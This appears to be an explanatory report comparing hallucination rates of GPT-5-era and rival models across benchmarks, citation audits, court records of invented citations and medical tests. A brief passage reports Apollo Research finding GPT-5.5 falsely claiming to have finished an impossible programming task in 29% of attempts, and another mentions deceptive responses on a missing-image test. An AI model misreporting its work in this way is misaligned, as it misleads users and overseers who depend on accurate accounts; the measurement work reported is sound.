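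Researchers at the University of Hong Kong ranked 37 Chinese and American models in a Chinese-language test. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* reports that GPT-5's thinking and automatic modes came first and second, just ahead of the Claude 4 Opus models. The school's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* describes a test that included questions with false premises but also counted failures to follow instructions, such as formatting errors. GPT-5's first place is therefore only partial evidence that it states fewer falsehoods.

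### How 4.5% and 65% can both be right

In OpenAI's first test on ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of GPT-5 thinking's claims were wrong. On HalluHard, the same model had an average hallucination rate of 64.8%. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different questions, tools and marking rules.

Most people ask chatbots about things the web covers well, while Fan and colleagues looked for questions that depend on rarely documented details. Suppose that one claim in twenty in ChatGPT came from questions as hard as HalluHard's, and that 73% of those claims were wrong, as in the three fields with citations. If 0.9% of the other claims were wrong, the overall rate would be 0.05 × 73 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 4.5%. The one-in-twenty share and the 0.9% rate are invented, but they show how a lawyer or researcher could see errors often while most users rarely see any.

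In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues also asked models about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models tended to decline questions about the invented works but guess about the real ones. The researchers suggest that the real works leave some traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. A test that uses only invented works may therefore make a model look more honest than it is.

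Search also explains part of the gap. OpenAI let the models browse in its ChatGPT test, whereas GPT-5 thinking had to answer HalluHard from memory. Search cannot explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 still had a hallucination rate of 38.2% on HalluHard with search.

The grading rules also differ. Under HalluHard's instructions for legal claims, a citation fails if any detail in it is wrong, such as the year, and a description fails if the source supports only part of it. A true statement with a misdated source therefore fails. OpenAI's grader looked for factual errors and reported major ones separately, so it may have passed the same statement or counted the wrong date as a minor error. HalluHard also requires models to cite a source for everything, which pushes them to state details they might leave out of an ordinary chat.

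The OpenAI figure is closer to what an average user sees with search on, and the HalluHard figure is closer to what a specialist sees when asking for detailed, sourced answers with search off, so neither is a general hallucination rate for GPT-5.

### Where the outside results and the developers disagree

OpenAI's figures show larger percentage reductions than HalluHard does, so differences in difficulty between the tests still matter. In OpenAI's ChatGPT test, GPT-5's reasoning version had a 53% lower share of wrong claims than its fast version. In HalluHard's three cited fields, reasoning lowered the share of failed claims by only 8%. From GPT-5 thinking to GPT-5.2 thinking, OpenAI's figures, as reported by Aigazine, show a 27% reduction in wrong claims, while HalluHard shows 16%.

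The percentage reduction was smaller on HalluHard than in OpenAI's test, but the absolute reduction was larger. The step to GPT-5.2 removed about 12 failed claims per hundred on HalluHard and only 0.3 wrong claims per hundred in OpenAI's test. A user with hard questions would therefore notice the improvement more.

Whether GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 depends on the test. It was less accurate than GPT-5 in OpenAI's own figures, and Monperrus also found more errors in the biography it wrote. On AA-Omniscience, however, GPT-5.1 was one of only three models with a positive net score when the test appeared, while GPT-5 scored about −10. The first two results are for longer answers, while AA-Omniscience uses short questions, where willingness to abstain counts for more.

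Some newer models from other companies also did worse than older ones on Monperrus's biography. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors, compared with one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Grok 4 made nine, compared with four for Grok 3. Each model gave only one answer, so these differences could be due to chance.

*HalluWorld* compares o3 with GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model, in a simulated grid world. On the test's twelve hardest settings, the average hallucination rate was 15.5% for o3 and 17.1% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Each model had the lower rate in five settings, and they tied in two. These results show no sign of the large improvement over o3 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on real-world questions, though they aren't clear evidence that GPT-5.5 is worse.

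A larger decline appears in a test of whether models admit failure. Apollo Research, the outside organisation that had tested GPT-5 for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a programming task it could not complete. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit failure on this kind of task, so a later model can apparently lose some of that honesty even while answering more factual questions correctly.

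## Do reasoning models still invent references and court cases without search?

A reference is harder to recall than most facts because it has many parts that must all be exact. A journal reference includes the authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages, and often an identifying number. A court citation includes the parties' names, the volume and page where the decision appears, the court and the year. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each of seven parts right, about 70% of its references would be fully correct. Mistakes are also hard to notice because an invented reference follows the same format as a real one.

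### Why models get published works wrong

Kalai and colleagues' bound on pretraining errors depends on facts that appear only once in the training text. They point out that references don't fit that description well. Authors publicise their work, so a paper usually appears on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The bound therefore does not explain why models so often get references wrong.

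Kalai and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that models may invent references because of how they store what they have read. A database of titles built from the same training text would return a stored title exactly or return nothing, but a neural network writes the title word by word and can produce a similar but incorrect one.

How often a work appears in the training text still seems to matter. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models recall highly cited papers word for word and tend to invent references where the real papers are rarely cited. The results of a large audit by Naser (2026), *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, fit this hypothesis. Naser asked ten models for references and looked them up in three databases. The typical real reference a model gave had been cited between 359 and 1,133 times, depending on the model,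 compared with 50 to 100 times for a typical paper in the same fields.

Naser also asked for each list three times. References that a model gave at least twice were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once. Models seem to have a limited stock of well-learned references, and asking for a longer or more specialised list probably leads to more guessing. An earlier study by Linardon and colleagues, which Naser summarises, found the same effect of familiarity in GPT-4o. The model fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

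### Three ways a citation can fail

A cited source may not exist, or it may exist but be cited with the wrong year, authors or page numbers. The citation may also be correct while the source does not support the claim. Readers can quickly discover an invented source by looking it up, but they have to read a real source to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

Studies classify faulty references differently. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* counts a reference as hallucinated only if no matching publication can be found. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, which used a periodontology exam, classes fabricated, inaccessible and unrelated sources all as "critically wrong". A citation to a real paper on an unrelated subject would therefore be critically wrong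 in the second study but not hallucinated in the first.

Automatic checkers also find some errors more reliably than others. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents on errors in legal citations. All but the weakest found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched case names. GPT-5 also found more than 80% of misquotations and misrepresented rulings, while weaker models found about half. None could reliably detect wrong page numbers, because for many cases only the commercial services Westlaw and LexisNexis provide the correct ones. A lawyer using such a checker should therefore catch most invented cases but may miss errors about real ones.

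### HalluHard's research and legal questions

HalluHard, the three-turn test that requires a source for every claim, covers both academic and legal references. Fan and colleagues based its research questions on papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The legal questions came from bar exams and an existing set of legal research questions. The table shows the share of claims that failed in each field. A claim failed if its citation was wrong or the source did not support it. Each figure is based on up to 1,500 claims.

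| Model | Legal questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 55.7% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 thinking | 70.0% | 93.5% |

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong or did not exist. The remaining errors are claims whose reference was correct but whose source did not support them.

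| Model | Reference wrong or non-existent | Reference correct, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Without search, more than a third of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference. That is an upper limit on how many sources it invented, because the grader rejects a reference if any detail is wrong. For example, the grader rejected a real physics article because the model gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. Fan and colleagues do not report how many of the faulty references were entirely invented.

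Search removed most of the faulty references for both models, but GPT-5.2 misdescribed real sources almost as often with search as without it. Fan and colleagues note that a paper's title appears in many places on the web, while its details usually appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources, which may be why search helped it more.

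The legal results are lower, but they are not rates of invented court cases. The grader also checked citations to statutes and constitutional provisions, some of which are among the most quoted texts in law. But the prompts asked for exact page references, and one wrong page was enough to fail a citation. The grader also sometimes failed real cases. A human reviewer who checked 100 of its legal decisions agreed with 94% of those about whether the reference was right and 86% of those about whether the source supported the claim. In one disagreement, the grader had rejected a real US appeals court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page.

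More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 with legal questions. Its failure rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at high effort. It also cited more distinct sources at high effort (920 against 647), so the improvement did not come from citing less. However, the failure rate was higher at medium effort than at low effort (33.5% against 28.8%). Search changed the rate by only two points, which is less than the gap between low and medium effort, so the change is weak evidence that search had an effect. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every effort level.

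### Asking models for a bibliography

Naser's audit is closer to a student asking a chatbot for a reading list. Through the developers' APIs, he asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI, and received 69,557. A program compared each reference with the databases and scored it out of 100, based mostly on the title and partly on the authors and year.

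In his main results, Naser counts a reference as hallucinated if it scored below 80. He also reports results with a cutoff of 65, which accepts probable matches. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | References given | Hallucinated, cutoff 80 | Hallucinated, cutoff 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
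| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |

The lower cutoff is probably more accurate. Naser had another model check a sample of references with web search, and it found that 71 of 75 probable matches were real, as were 8 of 75 references that the program had classed as hallucinated. With the lower cutoff, GPT-5 mini's rate is a little over half of GPT-4o mini's, instead of a quarter.

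GPT-5 mini also gave fewer references. With the lower cutoff, it gave 331 hallucinated references, 75% fewer than GPT-4o mini's 1,305, but it also gave only half as many real ones. Shorter lists of the same quality would have halved both numbers, so GPT-5 mini was also better at choosing which references to give. Anthropic's newer small model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, instead did worse than Claude 3.5 Haiku with either cutoff.

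Hallucination rates varied widely by subject. Across all models, Naser counted 26.6% of references as hallucinated in language processing and AI and 50.1% in structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls. Every model also did worse when he asked for recent works instead of foundational ones. He gives average rates of 74.1% for recent works and 55.0% for foundational ones, but both are higher than the audit's overall rate of 42%. He must have calculated them on a different basis, so only the direction of the difference is useful.

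When he asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Tests such as HalluHard therefore show what happens when a user insists on references, but a user who just asks a question may see none.

In a second audit, *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates for a newer model. They collected 375,440 references from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science. They checked only the titles, first in academic databases and then by web search, and allowed a difference of about one or two words in a long title. The share of references that failed this check ranged from 14% to 95% across models, with GPT-5 at 50.9% and Claude 4 at 21.8%.

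GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with the 11.4% that Naser found for GPT-5 mini. Larger models did better than smaller ones in both families he compared, and his models did best on AI, which is part of computer science. The title check probably doesn't explain the gap, because only 0.4% of references from real papers failed it. A more likely cause is differences in the prompts, such as the number of references requested and how narrow the subject was. Both audits are preprints, and neither gives a general rate for reasoning models.

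A third result lies between them. When neither model could go online, GPT-5 fabricated or garbled 39% of its citations, half as many as GPT-4o, according to a *Nature* news report reposted by Human Progress. In an early study described by Naser, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The later figures are not directly comparable, because they also count garbled references.

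### Checks by medical researchers

Medical researchers have checked GPT-5's references by hand, but mostly in ChatGPT, which can search the web. Their results are therefore better evidence of the references users may get than of those the model recalls without search.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 (7.1%) of the 2,736 references it gave in response to questions about orthopaedic guidelines. An earlier study found that ChatGPT-4o mini fabricated only slightly more, 7.9% of 2,556 references, although the two studies differed in their prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions. Other errors were more common than fabrication. Fewer than half of ChatGPT-5's references were correct in all seven parts checked, and only 8% of its answers contained no faulty reference.

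A smaller test of a later version had worse results. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* examined 45 references that ChatGPT gave when asked for sources listed in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Eleven were fully correct, 19 were real but contained errors, and 15 (33%) could not be found in PubMed. ChatGPT repeated some sources under several headings, and only four of the 36 different sources were fully correct, so most of the correct references were repeats. Because the test covered one answer on one subject, it is weak evidence that ChatGPT-5.3 invents more references than ChatGPT-5.

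A model can answer questions accurately and still give unreliable references. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 beat the average score of senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. This happened with both correct and incorrect answers, so confirming an answer is a poor way to check whether its source exists.

### Fewer, vaguer or more convincing inventions

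Newer models usually invent fewer references, but the evidence that they have learned to abstain is mixed. On Fan and colleagues' short questions about obscure or invented subjects, GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's model declined less often. Models abstained much more often on these short questions than in long answers, so a model asked for a full literature review is less likely to abstain when it lacks a source.

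A model can also avoid inventing sources by being vague. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* classifies the sources that chatbots gave in advice about a surgical condition in children. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 sources, but 34 mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify it, and three were fully verifiable. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39. Counting only fabrications makes Gemini look much better, although a doctor could check hardly any of its sources.

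The remaining invented references may be harder to recognise. Most of the references that Naser classed as hallucinated closely resembled a real publication, so a reader who searched for the title would probably find the work the model had garbled. But 37% of GPT-5 mini's hallucinated references, about 150, were only loosely similar to any real work, compared with 1–3% for nearly all models outside the GPT-5 family. If GPT-4o mini was within that range, it produced between 35 and 106 of these, despite giving more than twice as many references in total as GPT-5 mini.

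Naser also trained a program to spot hallucinated references from their text alone, using features such as the number of authors and the wording of the title. He tested it each time on a model whose references it had not seen in training. Given one real and one hallucinated reference, it picked out the hallucinated one 92% of the time for GPT-4o mini and 89% for GPT-5 mini. For Anthropic's models, the figure fell from 89% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 74% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These results suggest that newer models' hallucinated references look more like real ones, particularly for Anthropic's models. But the program was trained on labels from the strict cutoff of 80, which classes many real papers as hallucinated, so wrong labels may explain some of its errors.

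### Invented citations in courts and journals

Courts have recorded many cases in which people relied on invented citations. The main public list is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material hallucinated by AI, usually fake citations. It leaves out mere allegations of hallucination, though it includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It is not meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

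The list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since mid-December 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) puts the total at 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. A copy of Charlotin's page from April 2026 gives 1,352. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the total was 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 cases in the United States.

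This growth may come from more people using chatbots to write court documents, and from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more often, so it does not show that models have become worse. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The database cannot show which models invent the most cases, because courts seldom find out which tool the person used. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 321 that list the AI tool as "Implied", 145 that list it as "Unidentified", and only 117 that name one. About 57 of these 117 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude, but ChatGPT may have more users among lawyers. Entries that say "ChatGPT" also do not specify which model wrote the document or whether search was on. Between 30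 and 40 entries name products made for lawyers. In one of these cases, a lawyer admitted to using Westlaw's CoCounsel.

Even with complete records, we could not calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many documents people wrote with each model, including those whose citations were correct or whose errors went unnoticed.

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 research papers from eight AI and computer security venues. Their program flagged 2,530, which 16 people spent about a month checking by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, in 604 papers. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The increase is consistent with the spread of AI writing tools, but the earlier figure includes years before ChatGPT existed, so authors were already citing works that nobody can trace. As with the court records,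 readers cannot tell from the published papers which model, if any, supplied a reference.

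## Do the reductions hold in medical answers?

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 hallucinates far less than earlier models in difficult conversations about health. Outside researchers have since asked clinicians to grade GPT-5's answers, put invented diseases in their questions and asked models to explain clinical guidelines. The error rates they found range from about 2% to more than 80%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

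### The HealthBench figures

HealthBench is a public set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and that a person or model marks it as met or not met. For example, an answer about chest pain might earn points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose points for recommending a nonexistent drug.

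HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of the more challenging conversations, and HealthBench Consensus contains examples that at least two physicians validated. OpenAI measured hallucination on some of the conversations in both. The table shows OpenAI's error rates on these conversations, two other error rates, and each model's score on HealthBench Hard. "Local conditions" means differences between countries in diseases, standard treatments and access to care.

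| Model | Hallucinations | Errors in urgent situations | Failures to adjust to local conditions | Score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 46.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 40.3% |
| gpt-5-main | 3.6% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 25.5% |
| o3 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 31.6% |
| o4-mini | 11.9% | 11.2% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| o1 | 11.1% | 18.5% | 7.1% | 7.9% |
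| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 20.6% | 13.7% | 0.0% |

These figures match OpenAI's claim of an eightfold reduction from o3 to gpt-5-thinking (12.9 ÷ 1.6 = 8.1). GPT-4o hallucinated more than o3 here, so GPT-5's gain was not a reversal of an increase that came with o3. On biographies written without search, much of the gain was. The fast model, gpt-5-main, had a rate 77% lower than GPT-4o's, compared with 26% lower in OpenAI's test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

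OpenAI gives error rates for only three areas, and in each, gpt-5-thinking made at most an eighth as many errors as o3. The gain was smaller across all of HealthBench Consensus, where OpenAI reports scores of 95.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 92.8% for o3. The share that the model missed therefore fell by 40%, from 7.2% to 4.3%.

The card does not give the number of conversations in the hallucination test. If there were 250, a rate of 1.6% would mean about four faulty answers, and judging a few answers differently would considerably change the ratio to o3's rate. The health section also omits who or what graded the answers and whether the models could search the web. GPT-4o's score of exactly zero on HealthBench Hard raises the possibility that OpenAI chose the hard conversations partly because earlier models had failed on them. That would give newer models an advantage, as they have on conversations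 that users have flagged.

### Clinicians as graders

In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, four experts rated GPT-5's treatment recommendations. Only one expert reported any hallucinations, and most were not invented drugs or references. In a typical case, GPT-5 repeatedly recommended 4 mg of zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis, but cancer patients typically receive the drug every 3 to 12 weeks, generally for up to two years before doctors reassess.

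One expert called this advice a hallucination, and the other three called it incorrect. It would be equally harmful either way, but it counts toward the hallucination rate only if the grader calls it a hallucination. It was a hallucination in OpenAI's broad sense of a plausible false statement. The researchers thought an instruction to use only cancer guidelines would probably have prevented such errors, but they left it out to stay closer to real use.

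In the orthopaedic exam study *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a third of GPT-5's references were faulty, but its reasoning was usually good when it chose the right answer. When it chose a wrong one, its reasoning was often incomplete or inconsistent with the official explanation, although the researchers did not formally score those cases.

On medical images, GPT-5 improved on an older model in some respects but invented findings more often. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* reports a comparison with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-5 was better at identifying anatomy. Its accuracy in identifying disease was slightly higher on X-rays (67.9%, up from 66.7%) but lower on CT scans (30.1%, down from 36.4%). GPT-5 described at least one non-existent finding in 60% of examinations, compared with 46.8% for GPT-4V. From GPT-4V to GPT-5, the rate of such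 examinations rose from 51.5% to 73.8% for CT scans, from 19.6% to 26.4% for X-rays and from 60.6% to 64.9% for ultrasound.

This does not contradict the HealthBench result, because reading a scan is a different task from answering a health question in a conversation. The measure also counts examinations rather than findings, so a model that lists more findings is at a disadvantage.

### Invented diseases, symptoms and tests

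Patients and doctors sometimes include false information in their questions. To study how models respond, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one fabricated term, such as a made-up disease, symptom or test. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* reports that models often explained these terms confidently, as if they were real. In a second round, the researchers added a one-line warning to the prompt that the information might be inaccurate.

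Medical Economics (2025) reports that researchers tested six models on 300 cases and that hallucination rates without the warning ranged from 50% to 82.7%. A distilled DeepSeek model had the highest rate, while GPT-4o's was comparatively low at 53%.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) then repeated the test with GPT-5. They counted a run as a failure if the model adopted the fabricated detail or elaborated on it.

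| Model | Without a warning | With a warning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

The follow-up probably had 300 cases, like the first study, because 23 failures in 300 cases gives the 7.67% rate. With 300 cases per model, the 12-point gap between the models without a warning is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

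GPT-5 was therefore worse than GPT-4o by default but three times better when warned. Perhaps GPT-5 can usually recognise a suspicious term but accepts it unless told to be careful. Kirichenko and colleagues saw something similar in reasoning models that expressed doubt in the chain of thought but answered anyway. The warning may instead have made GPT-5 doubt every unfamiliar term, including the names of real but rare diseases. A test in which every case contains a fabricated term can't distinguish between these explanations.

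The 65% is also hard to compare with OpenAI's 1.6%, because the 65% is the share of made-up terms that GPT-5 accepted. Suppose, for illustration, that one health question in a hundred contained a made-up term. If GPT-5 accepted 65% of those terms, they would add only about 0.65 percentage points to its overall error rate. The risk is greater for software that processes medical records in bulk, where a single mistake in a note can carry over into everything the model writes about the patient.

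Mount Sinai researchers tested that situation in a larger study in February 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI repeats lies* describes more than a million prompts to nine models, drawn from real hospital discharge summaries with one fake recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by clinicians. Several models treated the falsehoods as real medical guidance. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, argues that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is true.

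Models also make up medical details when information is missing. Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked popular models to describe a medical image that he had deliberately left out. In 18% of cases, they invented a diagnosis based on the patient's age, gender and race instead of asking for the image, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*. On questions about chest X-rays, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients. In OpenAI's missing-image test, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses 9% of the time, but those questions were about charts and included no patient details from which to guess a diagnosis.

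### Harmless and harmful errors

A fabricated reference and a fabricated treatment both count as hallucinations, but the treatment could lead a clinician to harm a patient. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, sorted errors by what a clinician might do as a result. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B 100 questions about orthodontics, without search. In 45 of the questions they planted a fabricated element, such as a bracket system that does not exist.

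| What counts as an error | Share of the 500 answers |
|---|---|
| Any hallucination, including citations that the program failed to check | 89.8% |
| Any hallucination, excluding citations that the program failed to check | 74.2% |
| Invented appliances, which could waste time or money | 19.6% |
| Content that could change a patient's treatment | 13.0% |

The difference between the first two rows comes from 78 answers that failed only because a request to a reference database did not go through.

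On the broadest measure, the models ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama, but on content that could change treatment, they ranged only from 10% to 16%. Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer and Opus 3.0, so the broad measure mostly reflected how the models cite. A developer could substantially lower a model's rate on it by training the model to cite less, without making its treatment advice any safer. However, the study was too small to rule out a real difference in safety between the models.

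Content that could change treatment appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with a planted falsehood, but in only 1.8% of the others (5 of 275). The rate was similar whether the invented item was the subject of the question (29.0%) or a detail in a realistic one (24.8%). The 1.8% is a minimum, because the program checked for invented treatment protocols only in answers to questions with a planted falsehood.

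Human judgement mattered most for numbers. The program flagged 53 answers that contained unsupported figures, such as the force an appliance should apply. Allaf and Ozcan, both orthodontists, judged that 9 of these (about one in six) were wrong and 36 were acceptable but lacked a source. They could not decide on the other 8. They also decided which errors could change treatment, and other clinicians might draw the line elsewhere. The broad rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the rate of harmful errors across the six definitions they tried.

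### Questions based on guidelines

HalluHard is a three-turn test that requires a source for every claim. For its medical questions, Fan and colleagues selected guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and used GPT-5 mini to turn them into questions like those in a written exam. One question is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, including how they work and what they typically target.

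Each model's published average is the mean of its rates in four fields, so its medical rate is four times that average minus its rates for law, research and coding. For GPT-5 thinking, that is 4 × 64.8 − 46.9 − 87.3 − 41.2 = 83.8. Because the published figures are rounded, the calculated rates are accurate only to within about half a point.

| Model | Failed medical claims (calculated) |
|---|---|
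| GPT-5 thinking | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 88.3% |

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 11% lower than GPT-5's on medical questions and 29% lower on legal questions. Search lowered the rate much more, by two thirds for Opus 4.5 and by one third for GPT-5.2.

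A wrong citation is enough to fail a claim, so these figures do not mean that 84% of GPT-5's medical statements were false. In Allaf and Ozcan's audit, 84.0% of answers contained an unverifiable citation or a wrong attribution, but far fewer contained anything that could change treatment. HalluHard does not separate citation errors from errors that could change treatment, and its grader was a model, not a clinician. The human checks of this grader described earlier covered research and legal answers, so its accuracy on medical guidelines is less certain.

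Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai researchers raise safety concerns about ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes another guideline-based test, this one of a consumer tool launched in January 2026. Three physicians used the guidelines of 56 medical societies to determine how urgently the patient needed care in each of 60 scenarios, which covered 21 specialties. The researchers ran each scenario in 16 variations, which differed in details such as the patient's race or insurance, for 960 interactions in total. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the cases that needed emergency treatment. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

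OpenAI had reported an error rate of only 0.4% for gpt-5-thinking in urgent situations. Its test counted failures to inform the user appropriately, while in the other test physicians set a specific level of urgency. OpenAI's conversations also included potentially ambiguous situations. ChatGPT Health did badly on ambiguous cases but well on clear emergencies such as strokes.

Many of these failures were not hallucinations. In one asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health correctly noted early signs of respiratory failure but did not recommend immediate emergency treatment. A grader who looked only for false statements could pass the answer despite its dangerous advice.

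### Warnings and other instructions

A warning in the prompt helped less in a later Mount Sinai study, which tested whether models obey unsafe clinical instructions rather than whether they believe invented terms. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that researchers gave 20 open models 601 cases where a request conflicted with patient safety and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

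The researchers also repeated each test ten times under the same conditions. In 80.4% of these groups of ten, all the answers fell into the same category. In the rest the category varied, sometimes between safe and harmful choices. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle the same case safely next time.

The material a model receives can matter more than a warning. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* compares five set-ups of GPT-5 for assigning standard procedure codes to reports of brain tumour operations. The number of hallucinations ranged from 2 to 105 across the set-ups, including codes that do not exist and real codes the model misinterpreted. The same model can therefore look reliable or unreliable in a hospital, depending on the software around it.

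### Missing information

An answer can contain no false statements and still omit the warning a patient most needs. HalluHard checks only the claims a model makes, so it does not penalize omissions. None of Allaf and Ozcan's seven categories covers them either.

HealthBench's main scores penalise omissions, because an answer earns no points for a criterion it does not meet. Gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard with a hallucination rate of 1.6%, which suggests that its difficult answers fell short mainly because they were incomplete. The imaging study counted omissions separately and found that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4V on both false and missed findings, with an omission rate of 22.2% compared with 16.2%. The radiation oncology researchers also list the omission of critical steps among the potentially harmful errors.

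### Which models researchers have tested

Clinical studies take months to design, grade and publish, so they usually describe models that developers have already replaced. Allaf and Ozcan published at the end of September 2026 but queried their models in May and June. Two of their five models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, do not reason before answering, and they list no setting that would have turned on extended reasoning in Claude Opus 4.5. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* covers DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, both of which predate GPT-5.

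GPT-5.2, tested in HalluHard, is the newest OpenAI model with a medical hallucination rate in these independent tests. The small study of ChatGPT-5.3 checked only references. The claims about high-stakes or flagged conversations for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 come from OpenAI.

There is also little independent evidence for the main health claim, an eightfold reduction from o3. Omar and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the imaging researchers compared it with GPT-4V, and Fan and colleagues did not test o3. The claim therefore still depends on OpenAI's own test, although HealthBench is public and outside researchers could run GPT-5 and o3 on it.
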